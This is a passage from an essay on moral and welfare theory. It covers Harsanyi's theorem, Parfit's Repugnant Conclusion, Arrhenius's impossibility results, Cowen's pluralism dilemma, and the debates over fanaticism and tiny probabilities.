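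Horty's system can also derive priorities from further default rules. One rule might put rescues above promises, and another might reverse that order when someone's life depends on the promise, as with the insulin. But priority rules can also conflict, and then they need priorities of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unlikely that priority rules could cover every contingency. Courts take many of their priorities from precedent, but someone had to decide the first case without one, and later judges have to decide which cases are similar enough.

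People also have to learn the default rules. Thomason points out that a case that doesn't fit a rule may be evidence against it or merely an exception, and doubts that anyone has a good account of the difference. A similar problem arises when the logic itself is challenged with counterexamples. *Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* discusses an example of Horty's with two defaults, that people tend to live where they work and that they tend to live where their spouse lives. If a husband and wife work in different cities, it seems to follow that they live in one city or the other. That conclusion looks wrong, but the cause may be a missing default rather than the logic, namely that such couples tend to live somewhere in between.

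The formal work can still reveal things that informal argument misses. Horty built a model of David Brink's account of moral conflict and found cases in which it gave the wrong results. Thomason thinks these cases would have been nearly impossible to notice otherwise. Nair and Horty also show that the order of reasoning matters. You have to settle whether you can both rescue Max and meet Emma before you ask what you ought to do. Otherwise you might conclude that you ought to do both and then, because "ought" implies "can", that both must be possible.

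We could also treat Singer's rescue principle as a default rule. People in rich countries would then have a duty to give unless some other reason defeated it. A critic could accept the principle and still reject his conclusion by giving priority to such a reason, perhaps a parent's duty to her own children. The logic permits that ranking, but it would equally permit ranking dressing fashionably above famine relief.

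## Theorems about welfare and plausible axioms that conflict

Ross gave no formula for weighing duties against each other, and in Horty's logic someone has to supply the priorities. Economists have gone further with the narrower question of how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Utilitarians call an outcome better if the sum of everyone's welfare is higher, but the early utilitarians hardly argued for adding. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person but never tried to justify this. He did not explain, for instance, why the worst off should get no extra weight. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum from premises that do not mention adding.

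### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns *prospects*, which are possible outcomes with probabilities attached, such as an even chance of getting wet or staying dry. It has three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Society's ranking satisfies them too.
- If two prospects are equally good for every individual, they are equally good for society.

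If these are true, we can give every outcome a number for each person, its *utility* for them, so that the value of a prospect for society is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four axioms for it:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, at least one is as good as the other.
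- *Transitivity*: if prospect A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: the better of two prospects stays better when we mix the same chance of some other prospect into both.
- *Continuity*: if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other such gamble is worse.

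All four axioms are open to question. Completeness rules out prospects that cannot be compared. Continuity implies that some risk of death is small enough to be worth taking for a cup of tea. Tiny probabilities raise further problems when the stakes are enormous.

The axioms let us turn a ranking into numbers. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we give a banana utility 1 and a coconut utility 0. If a strawberry is exactly as good for her as a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.7. The utility of any gamble is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. We can use these numbers to judge which gambles are worth taking, but whether they also measure how well off Ann is is a separate question.

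Economists call the premise that connects individuals to society *ex ante Pareto*, because it applies before anyone knows the outcome. Harsanyi used it to exclude "the separate interests of a superindividual state". It also excludes the value that Moore attributed to a beautiful world nobody would ever see. The version stated above allows someone's utility to have no weight, or even a negative weight. A stronger version adds that a prospect is better for society if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, which makes every weight positive.

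Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem for two people who are dividing fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let society's utility be 0 when both get coconuts and 1 when both get bananas, and compare two plans that depend on the toss of a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Plan B | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

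Under either plan, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The plans are equally good for each of them, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good for society. Society's average utility over the two outcomes must therefore be the same for plan A as for plan B. Because the outcome where both get a coconut has utility 0, the value of pleasing both Ann and Bob equals the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

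This is a sum, but we still have to connect it to Ann's and Bob's own utilities. When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, society has to rank Ann's prospects as she does. Society's utility for her apple is therefore her own utility for it multiplied by a fixed weight. The same reasoning applies to Bob's strawberry.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A society that counted Ann's utility a thousand times as heavily as Bob's could satisfy every premise. To give everyone equal weight, we must be able to compare Ann's welfare with Bob's, and we must also assume that an outcome becomes neither better nor worse if they swap levels of welfare.

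The theorem also depends on everybody using the same probabilities. Suppose two men are considering a duel. Each thinks it worth fighting only if his chance of winning is at least 80%, and each believes his chance is 90%. Both prefer to fight, so the stronger version of ex ante Pareto requires society to favour the duel. But no single estimate of the probabilities can give both men an 80% chance of winning. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend to this kind of uncertainty, where people can disagree about the probabilities. Society then cannot always both respect unanimous preferences and follow its own theory of rational choice.

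### One kidney and two patients

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised an objection that applies even when everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose a hospital has one kidney for two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The doctor can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and going without is worth 0. If the doctor gives it to Ann, the sum is 1. If the doctor tosses the coin, the sum is 1 however it lands, so the expected sum is 1. The two options are therefore equally good by Harsanyi's formula, but many people think the toss is better because it gives Bob a chance.

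Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised this objection against the axioms for society's ranking, particularly independence. If it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have the kidney, the axioms imply that an even chance of each outcome is no better than either one. Ex ante Pareto does not imply this, because an even chance is better for Bob and worse for Ann than giving Ann the kidney.

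John Broome and others reply that the outcomes are not the same. If the doctor tosses a coin and Bob loses, he has at least been treated fairly, which he is not if she just gives the kidney to Ann. Once we describe the outcomes fully, we can give the toss a higher score without violating any axiom. This reply could protect the axioms from every counterexample if we were free to add a new feature to the outcomes whenever a verdict looked wrong. But people do care about fairness, the feature added here.

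Someone who favours the toss also has a reason to accept something like Broome's reply. Suppose the coin lands in Ann's favour. The doctor can give Ann the kidney or toss again. If the first toss makes no difference to the value of giving it to her, tossing again must be better for the same reason the first toss was, and the doctor should never stop. To avoid this, a defender of the toss has to say that giving Ann the kidney after a fair toss differs morally from giving it without one.

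### Whether the numbers measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to how Harsanyi interpreted the result. Utilitarianism is about the sum of welfare, whereas the theorem is about the sum of numbers that represent rankings of gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how the two can differ with an example in which utility is the square root of welfare:

| Welfare of two people | Sum of welfare | Sum of utility |
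|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

All of Harsanyi's premises can hold in this example even though the equal distribution is better than the unequal one with the same total welfare. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. The theorem leads to utilitarianism only if utility also rises linearly with welfare.

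That would follow if the value of a prospect for a person were always its expected welfare, a premise known as Bernoulli's hypothesis. But then an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it would be as good for you as keeping what you have. Broome has pointed out that this is not plausible at first sight. On the square-root scale, someone at level 5 should refuse the gamble, because keeping 5 has a value of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected value of only 1.58.

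So the theorem connects questions about risk with questions about inequality, but it does not show whether utilitarians or prioritarians are right. Given Harsanyi's premises and impartiality, if it is unwise to gamble with your own welfare at even odds, then it is also better to divide a fixed total of welfare equally among people. Someone who gives opposite answers about risk and inequality has to reject a premise.

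Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "twice as much welfare" had no exact meaning before Harsanyi's work. In Greaves's analogy, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" could mean twice the length or twice the volume. Similarly, people can often tell which of two lives is better without having a scale for measuring how much better. On this view, Harsanyi chose one of several reasonable scales, and Sen and Weymark's objection is about the meaning of a word.

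Other scales also depend on assumptions. One method from health economics measures welfare by how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health, but this assumes that the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare in its years. Another measures it by how many people we would have to help a little to do as much good as helping one person a lot. That assumes that we can add welfare across people, which is what Harsanyi was trying to prove. If Greaves is right, a utilitarian and a prioritarian could rank every prospect the same way and differ only in what they call a unit of welfare.

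### From a million happy people to a crowd

Harsanyi's theorem applies to prospects for a fixed group of people, but many choices affect who will exist. In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked how to compare populations of different sizes. He found an argument that, however large and happy a population is, there could be a much larger one that is better, even though its members have "lives that are barely worth living". Parfit could not accept this, and called it the Repugnant Conclusion.

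Let 0 be the welfare level at which going on living makes no difference to a person. A million people at level 100 have a total welfare of 100 million, and 101 million people at level 1 have a total of 101 million. Anyone who ranks populations by their total welfare therefore reaches Parfit's conclusion.

But people who do not add up welfare can also reach it, from principles that look much weaker. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, gives these principles names. With simple numbers, the argument is this:

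1. Start with a million people at level 100.
2. Raise them all to 101, and add a million other people at level 1. This is better by the *Benign Addition Principle*, that it is an improvement to make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living.
3. Now put all two million people at level 52. This is better by *Non-anti-egalitarianism*, that for the same people a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution make things better.
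4. Therefore, by transitivity, two million people at 52 are better than a million at 100.

We can then apply the same principles to the two million people, and go on in the same way:

| Start | Raise everyone by 1 and add as many people at level 1 | Equalise, with a small gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million at 100 | 1 million at 101, 1 million at 1 | 2 million at 52 |
| 2 million at 52 | 2 million at 53, 2 million at 1 | 4 million at 28 |
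| 4 million at 28 | 4 million at 29, 4 million at 1 | 8 million at 16 |
| 8 million at 16 | 8 million at 17, 8 million at 1 | 16 million at 10 |
| 16 million at 10 | 16 million at 11, 16 million at 1 | 32 million at 7 |

With these numbers, welfare falls towards 4 but never reaches it. If we use smaller increases and add people at levels closer to 0, we can bring it as near to 0 as we like. The conclusion doesn't depend on a long series of tiny steps. Huemer adds 99 million people at level 1 in one step and then puts all 100 million at level 3.

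Each principle is hard to reject. The addition makes the original million better off, and the new people have lives they are glad to have. Even if we ignore the interests of people who exist in only one of the two outcomes, as some philosophers think we should, the original million still gain. The levelling step increases total and average welfare, so it could make things worse only if equality itself were bad.

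Huemer has two arguments for transitivity. One is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with and less money. The other uses four separate goods, where A is better than B, B than C, C than D, and D than A. A and C together are better than B and D together, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But B and D together are also better than A and C together, because B is better than C and D is better than A.

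### What Arrhenius added

Parfit's argument leaves open the hope of a better theory that rejects a questionable principle and has no other serious fault. Since 2000 the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that make this hope much harder to sustain. He replaces the principles in arguments like Parfit's with weaker ones, until denying any of them seems almost absurd.

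In one theorem, for example, Arrhenius replaces benign addition with a condition about very bad lives. It requires only that adding some number of such lives to a population would be worse than adding any number of lives worth living. Another of his conditions is that one population is better than another of the same size if everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second. He proved that no ranking of populations, including those nobody has thought of yet, can satisfy a short list of such conditions and also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

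A philosopher could respond by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius's *One more axiological impossibility theorem* observes that all the earlier results relied on a ban on that conclusion, and instead uses a ban on something worse. Its condition is that a population of happy people is not worse than one in which many people live in agony and a vast number of others have lives barely worth living. Ranking populations by total welfare violates this condition too. If a million people live at −100 and 201 million at 1, their total is 101 million, which is more than the 100 million for a million people at 100.

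As Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, this problem arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not just for utilitarianism. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* says more generally that the theorems appear to show that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, so at least one of them must be false.

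### The cost of each way out

One way to reject benign addition is to judge a population by its average welfare. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (Sakamoto, 2022) illustrates the problem with this view using a population of ten people at level 10. Adding 100 people at level 1 would lower the average to about 1.8, but adding one person at level −1 would lower it only to 9. The average view therefore implies that it is better to create one person whose life is not worth living than 100 people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit also objected that, on the average view, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

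Another way to reject benign addition is to subtract a critical level, say 10, from each person's welfare, so that adding a life is an improvement only if its welfare is above 10. A life at 3 then counts as −7. A million people in torment at −100 add up to −110 million, while 20 million people at 3 add up to −140 million. So a world where everyone's life is worth living would be worse than a world where everyone is in torment, which is harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

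Parfit himself preferred to reject the levelling step. He suggested that losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, could make an outcome worse however much everyone gained in other ways. But he admitted that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and it is hard to see how such a small difference could outweigh any amount of food and medical care for other people. The encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) mentions another proposal, giving less weight to the welfare of future people, and notes that theories that avoid Parfit's conclusion have other counterintuitive results.

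The American philosopher Larry Temkin would give up transitivity. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, describes a case that Temkin published in 1987, with three possible people, one of whom is missing from each world:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World U | 2 | 1 | does not exist |
| World V | 1 | does not exist | 2 |
| World W | does not exist | 2 | 1 |

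Any two of the worlds U, V and W have only one person in common. Person 1 is in U and V and is better off in U, Person 3 is in V and W and is better off in V, and Person 2 is in W and U and is better off in W. If a world is better when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, then U is better than V, V is better than W, and W is better than U.

Temkin concludes that "better than" can form a circle. But the case depends just as much on the rule for comparing the worlds, which counts only one of the three people in each comparison. Sakamoto tried a stricter rule, on which a world is better only if all but one of the people are better off and the remaining person does not object. That rule also produces circles, whatever the number of people. One could therefore keep transitivity and instead reject the practice of ignoring people who exist in only one of the worlds being compared. Giving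 up transitivity would also make it harder to choose, because in a circle of three worlds each is worse than one of the others.

### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, calling it one of the few "genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics", and argues that the intuition against it is unreliable. He says that when people compare the two populations, they imagine living in each and prefer the happier one, without considering how many people get to live. They also picture a billion people much as they picture a million, and they underestimate how small amounts add up. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if someone could fold it in half fifty times.

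But large numbers cannot be the whole explanation. Sakamoto compares ten people at level 10, who have a decent life, with 101 people at level 1, who are barely surviving in poverty. The second group has the larger total, and we can easily picture 101 people, but their situation still does not seem better. Huemer can reply that we are bad at imagining a life only just worth living and picture a miserable one instead, which is a more promising explanation in this case.

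He also thinks that we undervalue people who do not exist yet. Jon and Mary are considering a third child, who would have a good life but cause them some inconvenience. A friend advises them that it would be better not to, which seems reasonable. They have the child anyway and call her Sally. Twenty years later, at a family dinner, the friend remarks that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. This sounds outrageous, though it is the same judgement in the past tense. Some of the outrage may be at the friend's cruelty in saying this in front of Sally, but it is hard to deny that her life now seems to count for more than it did before she existed.

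The argument is only about whether the outcome with the larger population is better. A duty to bring it about would require another premise, such as the consequentialist one that we ought always to produce the best outcome. Someone could therefore agree with Huemer and still think that people have no duty to have children.

### A rule that avoids both conclusions

In a paper on the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions, Sakamoto avoids both with a rule that satisfies several standard axioms of welfare economics. The rule adds two scores. The first increases with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the *n*th root of the product of *n* people's welfare levels), or zero if anyone is at or below level 0.

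The ceiling prevents a huge population with very low welfare from scoring much above it, so a population with high enough welfare will score higher. The rule also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding people with bad lives reduces the total and brings the mean down to zero, while adding people with good lives does neither.

Suppose the score for total welfare starts from 0 and has a ceiling of 10. A trillion people at level 100 score more than 100. If we add one person at level 0, the mean falls to zero and the whole population scores less than 10, which is lower than the score of one person living alone at level 11. Sakamoto considers this unacceptable and writes that the rule avoids the two conclusions only "superficially".

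The flaw is hard to repair. Sakamoto proves that no rule can avoid both conclusions if it satisfies a few modest axioms about equality, welfare and continuity, and also lets sufficiently large gains to everyone else make up for adding one person at level 0. Slightly stronger bans on the two conclusions lead to further impossibility theorems.

### The joint statement of 2021

Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021) declared in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* that a theory of population can be adequate even if it implies that conclusion. The 29 signatories, mostly philosophers and economists, included Broome and Greaves. They wrote that avoiding the conclusion "should no longer be the central goal driving population ethics research".

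Spears (2021), one of the signatories, explained that the group had no single view of the puzzle. It included people who accept Parfit's conclusion, people who have not made up their minds but see little at stake either way, and people who find the whole idea senseless.

Some readers of Spears's announcement objected that the statement offered little argument and relied on its signatories' reputations. One asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent people would not sign the opposite. Another reader replied that publishing a summary of good arguments is useful when a field has ignored them for years. The critics are right that signatures are not premises in an argument, and the statement's strength depends only on the arguments behind it.

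Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, supply one such argument. They say that philosophers have considered too narrow a range of cases, and that theories famous for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion also imply versions of it. For example, if 1,000 people will live at welfare level −10 whatever we do, adding ten people at level 100 would raise the average to about −8.9, but adding 100,000 people at level 1 would raise it to about 0.9. The average view therefore favours adding the 100,000. If every plausible theory has some implication of this kind, we cannot use such implications to choose between theories. Sakamoto answers that these cases do not necessarily seem repugnant, and that the proof depends on further assumptions.

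Budolfson and Spears also think the puzzle matters less for policy than people suppose. They report that even if birth and death rates around the world moved to replacement level immediately, the population in 2050 would be about 9 billion instead of 10 billion, which would reduce carbon emissions by only about 10%. Governments would have to cut emissions rapidly in either case, so they do not need to settle how good it is to have more people before they act.

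### Comparing the costs

One could also escape the theorems by refusing to rank populations at all. The philosophers Peter Geach and Judith Thomson denied that an outcome can be simply good, as opposed to good for someone or good in some particular way. If they are right, the ranking that Arrhenius's theorems describe does not exist. But it is then hard to explain why a future full of happy people would be better than a future full of *different* people in agony, since no one exists in both futures to be better off in one of them.

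So this way out, like all the others, requires giving up something that looks true. Where an impossibility theorem holds, everyone with consistent beliefs has to do this. A critic therefore cannot refute a theory of population just by pointing out a strange implication, but must show that some rival theory has more acceptable implications. The theorems do not determine which implications are worst. Most people would probably find the Repugnant Conclusion easier to believe than the claim that a world of torment is better than a world of modestly good lives. If so, that counts against critical levels of the kind described above, but the judgement rests on intuition and not on any theorem.

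The argument applies only where someone has proved such a theorem. If a theory of promising implied that promises made on Tuesdays are not binding, its defenders could not defend that implication by citing Arrhenius, because nobody has shown that every theory of promising must imply something equally strange.

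## How one value comes to outweigh all the others

One such theorem applies beyond population ethics. Cowen (1996) argued in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* that Parfit's puzzle is one case of a difficulty for any theory that weighs welfare against other values. The difficulty starts from the modest principle that more welfare makes an outcome better in at least one respect.

### Cowen's dilemma

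Tyler Cowen, an American economist, listed four conditions that a ranking of outcomes ought to meet:

- *Universal domain*: it can rank any two outcomes.
- *Total utility*: more total welfare makes an outcome better in one respect, though not necessarily better overall.
- *Value pluralism*: no single value can always win, given enough of it, however badly an outcome does on everything else.
- *Nonvanishing value*: extra welfare never comes to count for almost nothing. A large enough addition can always make up for some loss of another value.

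No ranking can meet all four conditions. Suppose one society has freedom, justice and art, and another has none of these, but we keep adding to its welfare. Universal domain requires us to compare the two at every stage. If the second society eventually comes out better, however badly it does on everything else, welfare has overridden the other values and pluralism is false. If it never does, its score keeps rising but stays below a ceiling, so the increases must shrink towards zero, which violates the last condition.

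Two rules for scoring welfare illustrate the choice. A good society has 100 units of welfare and other values worth 50 points, and its rival has only welfare. The unbounded rule gives one point per unit of welfare. The bounded rule gives 100 × W/(W + 100) points for W units, so the welfare score never reaches 100.

| Society | Unbounded rule | Bounded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Good society | 150 | 100 |
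| Rival with 100 units | 100 | 50 |
| Rival with 1,000 units | 1,000 | 90.9 |
| Rival with 10,000 units | 10,000 | 99.0 |
| Rival with 1,000,000 units | 1,000,000 | 99.99 |

Under the unbounded rule, the rival wins once it has more than 150 units, and with a million units it would win however good the good society's art and justice were. This is *swamping*, where one value has such large stakes that it decides every choice. Under the bounded rule, the rival never wins, but the last 990,000 units in the table add less than one point. A society with 10,000 units should therefore turn down a hundredfold increase in welfare if it meant losing one point's worth of art.

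Cowen thought nonvanishing value was the weakest of the four conditions. Giving up this condition makes only one value irrelevant, and only when there is already a great deal of that value, whereas swamping makes all the other values irrelevant. But he doubted that giving it up would solve the problem, because he could construct new cases that avoided any given ceiling.

### A recipe for new cases

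Many philosophers who want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion put a ceiling on the value of adding people, or of adding people with very low welfare. Cowen's new cases don't depend on adding people at all:

- *Methuselah*: one person could have two hundred ecstatic and profound years, or a vastly longer life in which each year is barely worth living.
- *The cure*: everyone on earth is about to die of a disease. Dialysis would give them all thirty more years barely worth living. A cure would give two billion of them thirty healthy, happy years, but the rest would die.
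- *The chairs*: everyone is already happy. A windfall could make twenty million people fantastically happy, or make every chair in the world slightly more comfortable.
- *Prometheus*: we can end the torture of one man, which would otherwise last two hundred million years, or prevent a slight discomfort in everybody's chair.

If we judge outcomes by adding up welfare, the first option in both the Methuselah and chairs cases is worse once the numbers are large enough. Suppose the windfall is worth 1,000 units of welfare to each of the twenty million people, and a better chair is worth a thousandth of a unit. The chairs then add more welfare in total if more than 20 trillion people get one. Everyone in the chairs example is well off, so a ceiling on the value of lives barely worth living makes no difference.

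The argument starts with an easy choice, then adds tiny amounts of value to the worse option, such as extra years, comforts or people, until together they outweigh the better option.

On a subtler proposal, welfare keeps its value but dignity declines as the number of people with low welfare grows. Each new life then brings a gain in welfare and an almost equal loss of dignity. Cowen replied that this misdescribes what people find repugnant. They think each such life adds very little, not that it adds a great benefit which a greater disgrace cancels out. The new people could also live on a distant planet, where they would have no effect on anyone else.

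Shelly Kagan had argued for strong duties to others by ruling out the considerations that might weaken them. Cowen concluded that if someone can find a counterexample to every theory, eliminating the rivals does little to support the one that remains.

### Double or nothing

The tiny amounts can also be probabilities. A gamble that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Hurka has a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying everything. If the world is now worth 1, the gamble's *expected value*, the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so anyone who maximises expected value will play. If the world survives, they will play again for the same reason.

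| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Value if it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |

Ten rounds raise the expected value by about 22%, but the chance that anything survives is only about 1 in 840. All of the expected value comes from the one outcome in which the player wins every round. There is also no best place to stop, because each further round raises the expected value, but a player who never stops loses everything with probability 1.

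Cowen put this gamble to Sam Bankman-Fried, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in a 2022 interview for Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, and said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He asked to assume that the second Earth was in a separate universe, since people from the first might otherwise have settled it anyway, and he wondered how a player could know that the offer was real, but he did not reject the gamble. Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, alluding to the St Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about a game with infinite expected winnings. Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

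In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). Some people have connected the crime with the gamble. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reprinted the exchange beside a report that the sentencing judge had called Bankman-Fried "willing to flip a coin" over the survival of life on earth. But we cannot infer why he took customers' money from his answer to a hypothetical question, or conclude from his conviction that his theory of value was false.

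Giving less weight to gains in a world that is already good does not rule out the gamble if the score has no ceiling, because some prize is always large enough to justify the risk. Suppose we score a world by the square root of its value. Doubling its value then multiplies the score by only 1.41, and 0.51 × 1.41 is 0.72, so the player should refuse. But if the prize is a world four times as valuable, the score doubles and the gamble is worth 1.02 again.

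A player who follows the bounded rule eventually stops. A world with 105 units of welfare scores 51.2, but a 51% chance of the maximum score of 100 has an expected score of only 51, so no prize can justify another round.

### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) derive a more general problem without assuming that anyone should maximise expected value. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

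After about 700 exchanges, your ticket has an even chance of working. After 50,000, it would give you a number of years written as 1 followed by 50,000 zeros, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and you die that night.

Every theory has to respond to such sequences in at least one of these ways:

- A *timid* theory says that a tiny fall in the probability of a prize can matter more than any increase in its size. At some point it tells you to refuse an exchange.
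- A *reckless* theory says that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize is better than any finite prize for sure.
- A *non-transitive* theory says that each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

If every exchange is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. We can make the final probability as small as we like by adding more exchanges, so a theory that is transitive and not timid must be reckless.

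If we give up transitivity, "better than" may form a circle and leave us with no best option, as in Temkin's case. Beckstead and Thomas concentrate on the other two responses and find both hard to accept.

### The case for fanaticism

Recklessness is nearly the same as *fanaticism*, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good beats any certain modest good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for it with a case called Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity will use it to buy bednets and certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that your money would allow infinitely many blissful lives to exist.

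Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ (10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe) and even if the bednets would save a billion people. For any fixed chance of success, a large enough finite number of lives would give the same result, so the value at stake doesn't have to be infinite.

Wilkinson admits that this seems absurd but argues that people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they also weaken the intuition that each of the devil's exchanges is an improvement, because most of those exchanges are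 between tickets that will almost certainly fail.

Wilkinson's stronger argument adapts Parfit's objection about the ancient Egyptians. In a theory without fanaticism, the better option must sometimes depend on events that none of the options can affect. Take the bounded rule, and suppose one project would certainly add 10 units of welfare while another has an even chance of adding 22 or nothing. If there is no other welfare in the history of the world, the certain project scores 9.09 and the risky one 9.02. If the ancient Egyptians enjoyed 100 units, the certain project scores 52.38 and the risky one 52.48. So the better project depends on how the Egyptians fared, although neither project could help or harm them.

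In a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this kind of argument against objections by Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell. The argument is hard to dismiss, but fanaticism has its own problems with choices that look easy.

One problem arises from the St Petersburg game, which offers a half chance of 2 units of value, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value would exchange any actual prize for a chance to play. Suppose you have tickets for two separate games. Whatever prize the second ticket wins, you would rather have the unplayed first ticket. It seems to follow that the first ticket is better, but the two tickets are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories in general face a version of this problem.

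A reckless person also becomes obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of some huge finite prize is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost certain that nobody can achieve infinite value. They could build a finite utopia, but they spend nearly everything on looking for a way to do it anyway. Each failure makes success less likely, but they keep looking as long as success remains possible.

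### Putting a ceiling on value

An upper limit on value keeps a small chance of a vast gain from outweighing everything else, and such a limit is plausible for some goods. After enough years of happy life, more years might add very little. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can be much less plausible, because another year of torture does not seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of torture.

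A ceiling also makes people extremely cautious when things are going well. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, two gambles depend on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | One hour of misery |
| Gamble B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | One hour and one second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years already brings a life close to the ceiling, the extra years in gamble B are worth less than a second of misery, so we should choose gamble A. This result involves no tiny probabilities, so we cannot blame it on our difficulty in imagining them.

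A theory that puts a ceiling on value can also still favor actions that will probably achieve nothing. Suppose the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but there is a small chance that their ancestors invented it. They must choose between an action that gives everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are true and one that gives the same benefit to only a few people if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already close to the ceiling, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The theory may therefore recommend the second action, even though the records are probably true.

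Placing the ceiling on the number of lives has a similar effect. Cowen noted that if astronomers found a large population on another planet, lives on Earth could lose most of their value. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, add that theories on which additional lives count for less as the population grows also have repugnant implications, given plausible estimates of how many people have lived or will live. Budolfson and Spears found much the same for the average view.

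### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. People do roughly this when they cross a road without considering the risk of a meteorite. But an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Ten years of happy life might be likely, while each exact way of spending those years is extremely unlikely. If we ignore every outcome below some probability threshold, we may therefore ignore all of them.

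Double or nothing has the same problem. Suppose we ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000. We would accept a plan to play ten rounds, since the chance of winning them all is 1 in 840, but reject a plan to play eleven. If we instead decide one round at a time, the chance of winning is always 51%, so it never falls below the threshold and we never stop.

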